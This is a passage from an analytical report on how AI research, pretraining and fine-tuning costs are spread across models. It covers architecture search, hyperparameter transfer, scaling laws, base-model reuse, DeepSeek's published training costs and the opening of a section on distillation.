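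GPT-3, BLOOM and OPT-175B date from 2020 to 2022, when pretraining made up most of the cost of making a language model. The earlier study of open models found a development share of about 50%, which agrees well with the median multiple of 2.2. The same group later reported a multiple of 5.6 for Olmo 3, measured in much the same way. This is the best evidence that the multiple has increased, since the comparison doesn't depend on leaked accounts or guesses about rental prices.

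The company figures also include more kinds of work than Cottier and colleagues counted. The estimates for BLOOM and OPT-175B cover work on a particular family of models, while a company's R&D bill also covers basic research, abandoned projects, models that it never released and experiments for its next generation. This broader scope may explain much of the difference between OpenAI's multiple of 10.4 and the 2.2. The Olmo 3 multiple is a better replacement for the older estimate when calculating what one family of models costs to develop.

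These multiples exclude researchers' pay, which is also a one-time cost. Cottier and colleagues estimated that staff costs, including company shares, made up 29% to 49% of the total development cost of GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Compute may therefore be the larger part of R in dollars, but a forecaster who counts only compute leaves out much of the developer's cost.

### Dollars, FLOP and the calendar

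Research probably accounts for a smaller share of FLOP than of dollars. Experiments use chips less fully than final runs do, so each dollar spent on them buys less arithmetic. Morrison and colleagues mistakenly write that the gap between research and final runs would be larger in FLOP than in dollars.

The size of the correction is uncertain. If OpenAI's experiments used chips half as efficiently as its final runs did, the final runs' share would rise from 9.6% of dollars to about 17% of FLOP. For that share to reach 50%, the experiments would have to be more than nine times less efficient. The Olmo 3 records suggest a much smaller difference. Development took 82.2% of the GPU-hours and 80.9% of the GPU energy, so the chips drew about 8% less power per hour in development than in final runs. However, power is only a rough indication of how much arithmetic a chip performs, and a company with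 hundreds of researchers sharing its clusters may waste more time than the Olmo team did.

Growth causes a more serious difficulty. A year's accounts compare that year's research with that year's final runs, but some of the research is for larger models that the company will train later. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, which leaves $3.3 billion for the first quarter. It reached $9.9 billion in the third quarter, according to the research firm Sacra. When spending triples in two quarters, the comparison depends heavily on whether one assumes that research benefits final runs after three months or after a year.

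OpenAI's spending has also grown quickly. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about triple the 2025 figure. Suppose that spending on final runs triples every year and that research serves models trained, on average, a year later. OpenAI's research in 2024 cost 9.4 times as much as that year's final runs, but it would have cost only about three times as much as the runs it served. Denain and Wu's one-quarter lag partly corrects for this. The right lag is unknown, and it is surely shorter for a last check on the learning rate than for a new method of reinforcement learning.

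Other research serves no model, because the idea failed or the company dropped the product. These costs still belong in R, since a developer can't know in advance which experiments will work. Only part of the $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent outside its final runs went toward the knowledge behind GPT-4.5. The money also paid for failed or abandoned projects and for work on GPT-4o, the o-series of reasoning models, the video generator Sora and whatever OpenAI was preparing for later years. OpenAI's accounts spread part of the research bill over several years, so the company apparently expected the results to stay useful for that long, though an accounting schedule is weak evidence of how long they do.

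## How one architecture or training recipe serves many models

Developers can reuse research without receiving any weights, by adopting a network description, a list of settings or a fitted formula, any of which fits in a short paper. They still start from random weights and pay for pretraining in full, so this spreads the research cost, R, over more models but leaves the pretraining cost, P, unchanged.

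An academic project gives some idea of how much computing a reused design can save. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum examined the logs of a language-processing model that Strubell had helped develop. The project took 4,789 training jobs and about 240,000 GPU-hours, while training the finished model once takes 120 GPU-hours. They estimated that adapting the design to a new dataset would take 24 jobs, or 2,880 GPU-hours, which is about 1.2% of the GPU-hours used in the original development.

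### Searching for an architecture

Researchers usually design a network by hand, but a program can also search for one. In work published in 2019, Google researchers used such a program to look for improvements to the Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. The program started with the original Transformer, generated variants, trained each briefly on translation, and used the better ones to generate more.

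The program tried about 15,000 candidates and dropped more than 13,000 at the first checkpoint. This kept the total to 979 million training steps, about a quarter of what it would have needed without early stopping. The researchers then trained the best 20 for longer and picked a design they called the Evolved Transformer. One version matched the original Transformer's translation accuracy with 1.03 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of training instead of 1.61 × 10¹⁹, or 36% less.

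Strubell and colleagues estimated that the search emitted 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide equivalent, about as much as five cars emit over their lifetimes. They noted that the search improved the best translation score by only 0.1 points on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality.

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, replied that the true figure was 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower. The group included the researchers who had run the search, so they had a stake in the answer but also knew what had happened. Their correction has two parts:

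- **The size of the runs, a factor of 18.7.** Strubell and colleagues assumed that the program trained full-size Transformers. It actually trained a smaller model, which cut the cost of a step by 2.3 times, on batches one eighth the size.
- **The place and the chips, a factor of about 5.** Strubell and colleagues assumed ordinary GPUs in an average American data centre, while Google used its own, more efficient chips in a more efficient building.

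Only the factor of 18.7 corrects a mistake about the search itself. The rest comes from replacing a hypothetical data centre with the real one. For a forecaster who counts FLOP, the correction is therefore about 18 rather than 88. The search took 2.91 × 10²¹ FLOP, about one eighteenth of the roughly 5.3 × 10²² FLOP that 979 million steps at full size would have taken.

Strubell and colleagues had also published a nearly exact figure for the search. The second row of their cost table, for Google's chips, lists 32,623 chip-hours, compared with the 32,633 that Patterson and colleagues give, and a price of $44,000 to $147,000. Strubell and colleagues made the mistake when they converted the work to GPUs, and their famous carbon figure used the GPU row.

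Outsiders often make larger errors than this. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) put the error in such after-the-fact estimates at a factor of 100 to 100,000 in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*. Those estimates are of emissions, which depend on the electricity supply and the building as well as the computation, so estimates of compute alone should be more accurate.

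### How many users does a search need?

Patterson and colleagues also objected to press reports that used the figure as if every new model needed its own search. A search is normally done once for a type of problem and a set of possible designs, and anyone can then use the result. They compared the search to a supercomputer simulation used to design an efficient light bulb, which nobody would count in full against each bulb.

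Whether the search pays for itself depends on how many people use the result, and the paper's figures are enough to work this out. Each translation model trained with the new design saves 5.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the search breaks even after

2.91 × 10²¹ ÷ (1.61 × 10¹⁹ − 1.03 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 500 models

Measured in electricity, the break-even point is nearer 750 models, because the new design used Google's chips a little less efficiently. If the search had been as large as Strubell and colleagues assumed, the break-even point would have been about 9,000 models.

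One large training run can save as much compute as hundreds of small ones. Google's chatbot Meena, which uses the Evolved Transformer, took 1.12 × 10²³ FLOP to train, 38 times the compute of the search that found the architecture. A saving of less than 3% on Meena alone would therefore have offset the search. Patterson and colleagues calculate that Meena's emissions were 48.5 tonnes lower than they would have been with the ordinary Transformer, a reduction about 15 times the search's own emissions. They appear to have assumed the same saving as in the translation results.

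That assumption matters because the advantage may not carry over. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, rebuilt more than 40 proposed changes to the Transformer in one codebase and tested them under the same conditions. Most made no meaningful difference, and the Evolved Transformer was in a group of architectures that generally performed poorly. The test was strict because they didn't tune the settings for each design, but developers want an architecture that works without months of adjustment. Few of the widely used models had adopted any of these changes.

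Patterson and colleagues are right that a search is a shared cost, but they show only one case where it was clearly worth its cost. The number of users varies enormously between designs. By 2021, GitHub users had copied the code for EfficientNet and EfficientDet, two families of image models found by automated search, more than 4,000 times. Many of those copies probably never led to a training run, but even a fraction of them would mean many users.

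### One network for many devices

Phones differ in speed and memory, so the best image-recognition network for one phone may be too slow for another. A developer can run a new search for each device, or try to do the search once for all of them. *Once-for-All* (Cai, Gan and colleagues, 2019) took the second approach. Its abstract opens with the five-cars figure for the conventional approach of searching separately for each device.

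Cai and colleagues train one large network that contains more than 10¹⁹ smaller ones. They train the full network first, then gradually include versions with smaller filters, fewer layers and narrower layers, all sharing the same weights. This takes about 1,200 GPU-hours. They then measure the accuracy of 16,000 of the smaller networks, which takes another 40 GPU-hours, and use the results to train a program that predicts the accuracy of the rest. To choose a network for a new phone, they look up how fast each operation runs on that phone and search for the most accurate network that is fast enough. The search takes almost no computation because it uses predictions instead of training runs.

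The paper gives each method's cost as a function of N, the number of devices. Dividing by N gives the cost per device in GPU-hours:

| Method | Total for N devices | 1 device | 3 devices | 40 devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MnasNet, new search each time | 40,000N | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| ProxylessNAS, new search and training each time | 500N | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| MobileNetV3, new training each time | 180N | 180 | 180 | 180 |
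| Once-for-All | 1,240 | 1,240 | 413 | 31 |
| Once-for-All with extra training for each device | 1,240 + 75N | 1,315 | 488 | 106 |

Once-for-All's shared network takes less compute than MnasNet even for a single device. It takes three devices to use less than ProxylessNAS, whose search is much more efficient than MnasNet's. The row for MobileNetV3 includes no search compute, so Once-for-All needs seven devices to use less compute overall, or twelve with the extra training.

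Cai and colleagues describe the total computing time as constant, but this holds only for the basic version, which reached 76.0% accuracy on the ImageNet test. Extra training for each device raised accuracy to 76.9%, but it makes the total time grow with the number of devices. With 40 devices, this extra training takes up 75 of the 106 hours per device.

Part of the saving comes from the trained weights that the small networks inherit along with the shared design. When Cai and colleagues trained the chosen designs from scratch, the networks were less accurate. AutoSlim, another method in the comparison, shares a 180-hour search across devices but trains a new network for each one, so every device still needs at least 300 hours. When developers share only a design, the time needed to train each network usually limits the saving in this way.

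### Tuning a small model and training a large one

After choosing an architecture, developers must choose settings such as the learning rate. They would like to find these on a small model, but when networks are set up in the usual way, the best values change with size. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) reports one test in which the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten as the network grew from 256 to 8,192 units wide.

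The reason resembles a fact about sums. If you add n random numbers that average zero, the typical size of the total grows with √n. A multiplier that brings the total to a convenient size for n = 100 is therefore ten times too large for n = 10,000. But if you write the multiplier as α/√n, the same α works for both.

Yang and colleagues worked out the corresponding corrections for each part of a neural network. Their method, µTransfer, has three steps:

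1. Set up the large model so that the starting weights and learning rate of each layer scale correctly with width.
2. Build a small version in the same way and try many settings on it.
3. Copy the best settings to the large model and train it once.

They tested it on a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights. The small model had 40 million, and they trained it 467 times: 350 times on 4 billion tokens and 117 times on 16 billion. The compute for a training run is roughly proportional to weights multiplied by tokens, and the large model trained on 300 billion tokens, so tuning cost

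40 million × (350 × 4 billion + 117 × 16 billion) ÷ (6.7 billion × 300 billion) ≈ 6.5%

of pretraining, which the paper rounds to 7%. Trying the same number of settings on the large model itself would have cost up to 467 times as much as pretraining.

The tuned model did better than the original GPT-3 of that size on most tests. This comparison is less reliable than the cost figure because the tuned model also used a different form of attention and higher numerical precision, either of which might have helped.

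The tuning takes the same amount of compute however large the final model is. For the full GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, the same 467 small runs would have used about 0.25% as much compute as pretraining, provided the settings still worked at that size. Several models can also share one round of tuning. Yang and colleagues tuned a 13-million-weight model once and used the settings for both BERT-base and BERT-large, two of Google's language models. The search took about as much compute as pretraining BERT-large once.

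These low percentages are compatible with research budgets several times the size of the final runs because µTransfer covers only a handful of numerical settings. It doesn't help choose training data or decide which ideas to try, and settings meant to prevent overfitting (memorising the training data) don't carry over well. Yang and colleagues warn that the method may not be enough for fine-tuning on small datasets, or for new data and tasks. The Olmo team's development costs were highest, relative to the final runs, in these later stages of training.

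### Planning with scaling laws

Developers also have to decide how large a model to train and on how much data. They usually do this with a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's error to its training compute:

loss = E + a ÷ Cᵇ

Loss measures how badly the model predicts text, C is compute, and E is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. A developer trains a series of small models, fits E, a and b to the results, and extrapolates to predict the loss of the large run. The developer can also estimate the best balance between weights and data by comparing models of different sizes at each level of compute.

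The rule for dividing compute between model size and training data became one of the most widely shared results in AI. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan published a version that put most of any extra compute into larger models and relatively little into more data. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper replaced it in 2022 with the rule that both should grow in equal proportion, so that a hundred times more compute means ten times the weights and ten times the data. Later work traced the error in the Kaplan rule partly to the small models used to derive it.

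Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, calculate that at 2023 compute levels, a developer using the Kaplan rule would have needed 3.7 times as much compute as one using the Chinchilla rule. They don't know how many developers followed the Kaplan rule, but all who did wasted compute because of the same mistake, and they wasted more on larger models.

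The fitted numbers are harder to share than the method. Gundlach and colleagues found b = 0.093, while the Chinchilla paper, which used different data and a different way of splitting text into tokens, had 0.154. A developer with new data would probably have to pay for new small runs, even if the form of the law stayed the same.

### Recipes that stop working at larger scale

A change that helps a small model may do nothing for a larger one, or make its training fail. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested newer changes to the Transformer, using the same data and settings for each. They count 20 designs, including the unmodified baseline. At 1.2 billion weights, only two changes clearly improved the model after a statistical correction for testing so many. They raised its score on a set of twelve tests by 0.9 and 0.7 percentage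 points.

When Zhao and colleagues moved to 3 billion weights, one of those two, HybridNorm, failed to train in all three attempts. Better settings might have made it work, but finding them would have taken more research. Among the promising changes that did finish training, the ranking at 3 billion weights had little relation to the ranking at 1.2 billion.

Their results also show a weakness of planning with scaling laws, which normally predict loss. One change, Sigmoid Attention, raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered accuracy on the tests by 16 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at the loss could have thought it nearly harmless.

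Recipes also go out of date, though at different rates. The Kaplan rule lasted about two years, while the Transformer has been in use since 2017. Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern Transformer with one without several later improvements and found that both benefited from extra compute at almost the same rate. It therefore makes sense to spread the cost of a basic architecture over many more models than the cost of particular settings.

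### Gains that grow with compute

Even a recipe that works at every scale may be worth much more to a large developer than to a small one. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of this gain by removing improvements from a small model one at a time. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a factor of 10. Adding published estimates for improvements they couldn't test still left the total below 100.

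They found most of the missing gain in the move from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to Transformers. The advantage of the Transformer grew with compute. It was about 8 times more efficient at a low level of performance and 29 times at a higher one. By extrapolation, it was 77 times more efficient at the compute levels of 2017. Their full reconstruction for 2023 is

352 (Transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla rule) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

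The two changes whose value depends on scale account for 88% of this gain, measured logarithmically. A developer training with only 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained perhaps a factor of 20 from the same decade of research.

These figures depend on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million weights, while the 2023 figure is for runs of about 10²² FLOP. A small error in the slope for LSTMs would change the figure of 352 considerably. The direction of the effect seems more certain than its size, because other researchers had already found that Transformers gain more from scale than LSTMs do in speech recognition.

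If the effect is real, some of the apparently steady progress in algorithms comes from a single old discovery becoming more valuable as budgets grow. Forecasters often assume instead that better algorithms help equally at every scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) bases its main estimate of progress on this assumption and considers the alternative in an appendix. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes an extreme version of the alternative, in which better algorithms stop helping once they get too far ahead of the available training compute. In that case, a sudden leap in research would bring little benefit until developers had enough compute to use it.

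Scale dependence also makes research more expensive. µTransfer saves compute because a small model can stand in for a large one. If an idea looks mediocre on small models and works well only on large ones, researchers have to run large experiments to find that out, and they may abandon the idea too early.

### Secrecy and imitation

The Google researchers released the code for the Evolved Transformer, Yang and colleagues released theirs for µTransfer, and the scaling rules appeared in public papers. When a company keeps a recipe secret, it can spread the cost only across its own models, and its competitors have to repeat at least some of the work.

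Developers who follow a breakthrough don't have to repeat all of the original research, because they know what is possible and therefore where to look. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several companies followed within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, compared with a very speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. This suggests that a follower can use a smaller training run, but it doesn't show how much DeepSeek saved on experiments.

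Imitation also takes time. A company that learned a competitor's method on the day of release might still need three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept improving. Leading companies also learn from smaller ones, by reading what they publish and hiring their researchers, just as smaller companies learn from them. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copying methods could make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute. Imitation has not freed MiniMax and Z.ai from most of their research costs either.

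Suppose that K companies want the same recipe, which costs the leader R to develop, and that each follower saves a fraction s of that cost by learning from the leader. The field as a whole then spends

R × [1 + (K − 1)(1 − s)]

With five companies, the field spends R if the leader publishes everything a follower needs (s = 1), 3R if followers save half (s = 0.5), and 5R if nothing gets out (s = 0). Nobody has measured s well, and it probably varies widely, from nearly 1 for a published scaling rule to much less for a reinforcement-learning method that depends on unpublished data and practice tasks.

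## How one pretrained model serves many fine-tuned ones

Adopting a published recipe saves a developer research, but the new model still starts from random weights. Starting from a base model's weights saves the pretraining as well, so it spreads both R and P over more models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, makes the same distinction, counting a model as derived if its developer started from another model's weights but not if the two share only an architecture or code.

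Fine-tuning adjusts weights in much the same way as pretraining, but it starts with weights that already reflect trillions of tokens of text, so it only has to add what the task requires. The derived model usually inherits the base's limits too. It keeps the same architecture and normally the same way of splitting text into tokens, and it lacks information about events after the base's data ends unless someone trains it on newer text. The data for DeepSeek's V3 base ends in July 2024, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model the company built from that base.

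Fine-tuning has also become cheaper. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) describes LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra numbers. For GPT-3, this meant training about ten thousand times fewer numbers. Combining LoRA with quantization, which stores weights less precisely, cut the memory needed for fine-tuning by a factor of 15. The amount of arithmetic falls much less, because every example still has to pass through the whole model.

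### When a base pays for itself

Suppose that training a model from scratch for one task costs S, while fine-tuning a base for it costs m. For N tasks, separate training costs N × S and the shared base costs P + N × m. The base is cheaper overall once

N > P ÷ (S − m)

This comparison makes sense only if fine-tuning and training from scratch reach the same performance. If fine-tuning costs as much as training from scratch, it saves nothing to offset the cost of pretraining the base model, no matter how many models are fine-tuned from it.

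Shoghi, Kolluru and colleagues (2023), in *From Molecules to Materials*, give all three numbers for JMP, a model that predicts properties of molecules and materials. They pretrained its large version on about 120 million atomic structures, which took around 34,400 GPU-hours. They then compared it with the same network trained from scratch on their downstream tasks, 40 in all. Training from scratch took about 3,300 GPU-hours for the whole set, and fine-tuning JMP to the same accuracy took about 275. The break-even point is therefore

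34,400 ÷ (3,300 − 275) ≈ 11.4

sets of tasks, or roughly 455 tasks of this kind. Shoghi and colleagues write that the faster fine-tuning recovers the cost of pretraining, but on their own tasks it recovered only about 9%.

The true break-even point could be higher, because a developer without a pretrained model would sensibly train a smaller network, which presumably costs less. When trained from scratch, the large network did 8% worse on average than a version about an eighth the size, because it overfitted the small datasets.

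However, the calculation leaves out JMP's accuracy advantage, because it counts fine-tuning only until the model matches one trained from scratch. With further fine-tuning, the large JMP model did 59% better on average. Training the from-scratch network for longer wouldn't have closed that gap, because it had too little data. Producing more data takes a lot of computation, since the labels come from quantum-chemistry calculations. One of the pretraining datasets took about 400 million CPU-hours. For a chemist who needs the extra accuracy, S has to include producing a much larger dataset, and far fewer than 455 tasks might justify pretraining the base model.

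Language models are a simpler case because a few thousand example conversations alone aren't enough to train a good chatbot, so building one from scratch includes pretraining. Then S = P + m, and the break-even point is P ÷ P = 1. The base model adds no cost for the first fine-tuned model and saves P on every later one that would otherwise have needed its own pretraining.

### Pretraining as saved data

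An early attempt to measure what a base contributes expressed it as an amount of data. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained models of many sizes at OpenAI to predict Python code. Some started from random weights and others from pretraining on English text. For each pretrained model, they worked out how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed to do equally well from scratch. When Python was scarce, this saving followed a simple formula:

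saved data = k × Dᵃ × Wᵇ

D is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning, and W is the number of weights, excluding those that encode vocabulary and position. For the move from English to Python, k was 19,000, a was 0.18 and b was 0.38. With 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives a saving of about 140 million characters, nearly 500 times the data used. Hernandez and colleagues report a measured saving of about 1,000 times, so the formula can be off by a factor of two.

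Pretraining saves about 2.4 times as much fine-tuning data when the model is ten times larger. With ten times as much Python code to fine-tune on, the saving grows by only half, so pretraining matters less as task data become plentiful. With enough Python, the smallest models did better when trained from scratch. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification, because pretraining seemed to leave the weights less able to adapt.

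The paper also compares training compute but leaves out pretraining. Its rationale, that this makes sense for someone using an existing model, is correct, but the comparison doesn't help a developer who has to decide whether to pay for the base model.

The formula has no term for how long the base was pretrained. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) includes one:

loss = (G + A ÷ pᵃ) ÷ fᵇ + E

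Here p is the amount of pretraining, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and the other letters are constants fitted to each case. More pretraining shrinks the A term but leaves G unchanged. Pretraining therefore multiplies the task data by a limited factor, and where G is large, even an enormous base saves little. As a result, P yields different amounts of m for different users of the same base.

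Later work supports the finding that larger models gain more. In particle physics, *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) reports that one pretraining mixture lowered the loss at all twelve model sizes tested and helped larger models more. For document search, *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026) estimates that spending a fine-tuning budget on a larger pretrained model is about 1.46 times as effective as spending it on more task data. That comparison again leaves out P, which is higher for the larger model.

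The kind of pretraining also matters. In *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026) pretrained more than 120 models on heart recordings. Some learned to predict doctors' diagnoses, while others learned from the recordings alone. On unfamiliar datasets, the models that learned from recordings alone were up to 16 times more data-efficient, judged by how steeply the error fell as the pretraining data grew. A base model that learns only the labels its developers chose may be useful for fewer later tasks.

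*Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts* (Peña and Herbold, 2026) is the most direct recent test. It compares existing models with randomly initialised ones after the same training on bug reports, programming questions and similar text, matching either the number of tokens or the compute. After 3.3 billion tokens each, the models trained from scratch scored about 11 percentage points lower on software-engineering tasks. Only small models trained from scratch on plenty of tokens came close to the existing ones. The extra training raised the existing models' scores by only about two points on average, so they had already learned most of what they needed in their original pretraining.

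### What DeepSeek paid for R1

DeepSeek has published costs for both a base model and a model derived from it. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2,664,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips. Extending the length of text it could handle took another 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. At $2 per GPU-hour, the total is $5.576 million. According to the report, this excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data", which is most of R. V3 also benefited from earlier research, since it uses two designs that DeepSeek had tested in V2.

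DeepSeek then used the V3 base to make R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, and R1, which also trained on written examples. Training R1-Zero took 512 chips about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. Training R1 took 41,000 GPU-hours, and creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000. The published cost of all three steps was $294,000, about a twentieth of the cost of the base.

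The cost of R1 therefore depends on what a developer already has:

| What the figure includes | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour | Who would face this cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1's own training | 41,000 | $82,000 | A developer with the V3 base and the fine-tuning data |
| Also R1-Zero and the fine-tuning data | 147,000 | $294,000 | DeepSeek, once the V3 base existed |
| Also the V3 base | 2.93 million | $5.9 million | A developer with the recipe but no base |
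| Also research, at Olmo 3's ratio | 16.4 million | $33 million | A developer with neither |

The last row is only a rough guess, which multiplies the row above by the factor of 5.6 that Morrison and colleagues measured for Olmo 3. DeepSeek's table omits some of its research, including trials of the R1 method on a model with 30 billion weights. The highest figure is 400 times the lowest, and most of the difference comes from the base model and the research.

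The two models are also less separate than the table suggests. DeepSeek used a model from the R1 series to teach V3 reasoning during V3's post-training, and V3's 5,000 hours don't include the compute used for that model. DeepSeek later used R1's outputs to train six smaller models built on other companies' base models.

*Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that DeepSeek released another version of V3, V3-0324, in March 2025. The line continued as far as V3.2. If the base model's GPU-hours were divided equally among V3, R1-Zero, R1 and V3-0324, each model's share would be about 696,000. That is still nearly five times what DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, R1 and their data together.

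### How many models share a base

Outside developers can increase N for very little money. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) collects the costs of several small reasoning models built on DeepSeek's releases. DeepScaleR took 3,800 hours on Nvidia's A100 chips, or about $4,500, and Open-RS3 took 96 hours on the cheaper A40. *Glasseek* (2026) describes turning Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weights model, into a search agent, which took about 240 GPU-hours of supervised fine-tuning and 1,536 of reinforcement learning.

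At these prices, popular base models have many descendants. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and arranged them into family trees. In one example, a model from IBM's Granite 3.1 series had 146 descendants, many from independent developers.

However, these counts are too high to use as N because they include quantized versions, which need little or no further training, and merged models, which combine the weights of existing ones. They also omit some real descendants, because developers don't always record which model they started from.

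Using them in the break-even rule has a further problem, because the saving of S − m is real only if somebody would otherwise have trained the model from scratch. A hobbyist who spends $4,500 on a derived model would not have spent millions on pretraining, so the base made a new model possible without saving anyone P. Such models may be valuable, and they lower the average cost per model, but they aren't evidence that the field avoided 146 pretraining runs.

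### Replacing the base

N also stops growing, at least for the base's own developer, when a better base arrives. DeepSeek published its V3 report in December 2024. In 2026 it replaced the V3 line with two new bases, described in *DeepSeek-V4*, and within months it had trained a third, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*. A common approximation puts training compute at six FLOP per active weight per token, where the active weights are those the model uses for a given token:

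| Base | Active weights | Training tokens | Approximate FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| V4.1-Flash | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ |

The three base models of 2026 together took about five times as much compute as V3's base model. The newest roughly matches V4-Pro's base in knowledge, reasoning and coding with a third of the total weights, so DeepSeek has little reason to build more models on V4-Pro's base.

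A company could instead keep training its old base model, but new architectures often make this impractical. A model's weights are trained for a specific architecture, and companies change architectures between versions. DeepSeek, for example, changed how its models handle long text in both V4 and V4.1.

Reused base models may also learn more slowly. In *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, Liew and Kato (2025) ran more than 450 experiments on models with up to a billion weights. Models that had been pretrained for longer started the next stage of training in a better position, but each additional token then helped them less. In one test, they doubled the size of a pretrained model by copying its layers and trained it further. It began ahead of a model of the same size trained from scratch, but the latter eventually overtook it.

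This happened even though the comparison treated the old base as free. By the break-even rule, S had fallen below m, so reuse no longer saved anything. The experiments were small, and Liew and Kato could not confirm another prediction of their formula, that lightly trained bases would eventually overtake heavily trained ones. Their results give reason to expect reuse to work best when the derived model needs only a little more training.

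A company's own N is roughly the number of models it derives per year times the number of years a base stays competitive. If it makes six models a year and replaces the base after eight months, only four models share P. Outsiders may keep using the old weights for years, but a developer that needs the strongest available model has to wait until someone pays for the next base.

### When post-training outgrows the base

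If a developer would otherwise have to pretrain its own base model, inheriting one saves P ÷ (P + m) of the total compute, where P is pretraining and m is the additional training. The saving was 99.8% for V3's own post-training and 95% for R1, counting R1-Zero and the data. For Composer 2.5 in 2026 it was only 15%, because Cursor's additional training took 85% of the compute. The three models had different developers and purposes, so these figures don't establish a trend, but reinforcement learning explains much of the difference.

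According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models used to take about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, developers learned to use far more post-training productively by training models to reason. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pretraining roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, the cost of pretraining a model falls from $200 million to $20 million, while post-training still costs $2 million.

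OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a base model as large as GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time, because competitors were catching up and reinforcement learning on a larger model is slower and needs expensive trials. So OpenAI put as much post-training as it could into a smaller model. The resulting model, GPT-5, outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, probably with less training compute.

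That comparison covers only final training runs. OpenAI's total spending on R&D compute, including experiments, was on course to nearly double in 2025, to about $9 billion, so GPT-5 may well have cost more to develop. OpenAI probably spent some of what it saved in P on R, to work out how to do the post-training.

Epoch AI also cites an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. Starting from one hundredth of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining in eight months if pretraining compute stayed the same. Epoch AI expected such growth to last little more than a year, because post-training would soon take up most of the training budget. After that, it could grow only as fast as the budget.

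Leading developers seldom publish the split, so it's hard to tell how far this has gone. DeepSeek reports that it scaled up the data, tasks and attempts in V4.1-Flash's reinforcement learning, but doesn't give GPU-hours. Cursor's 85% is for adapting another developer's base model to one profession, and the share may be much lower for a general model.

Models can also share the cost of expensive post-training. A developer can start from a model that has already learned to reason, so the new model builds on the earlier reinforcement learning. Chan and colleagues describe another arrangement, in which different groups fine-tune the same base model for separate skills and then combine the results. DeepSeek did this within one company with its V4 specialists.

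When a developer replaces its base model, it can reuse the practice tasks but has to run the reinforcement learning again on the new weights. A developer that replaces its base every year therefore has to recover the cost of both pretraining and reinforcement learning from the models it derives that year.

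## Distillation and the cost of the teacher

Fine-tuning reuses a model's weights, so the new model normally keeps the same size and architecture. Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, so the student can have a different size and architecture, and its developer may never see the teacher's weights. Someone has to train the teacher first, though, and whether distillation saves compute depends largely on whether the teacher's training compute is counted.

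### Learning from another model's outputs

In ordinary pretraining, the target for each prediction is the word that actually comes next. If a text reads "The cat sat on the mat", the training procedure rewards the model for giving "mat" a high probability and treats every other word as equally wrong. A teacher might give 60% to "mat", 25% to "floor" and 5% to "sofa". A student that trains on the whole list also learns which alternatives are plausible. For each token, its loss is

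−Σ t(w) × log s(w)

Here t(w) and s(w) are the probabilities that the teacher and student assign to word w, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Developers often train the student on a weighted mix of this loss and the ordinary one.

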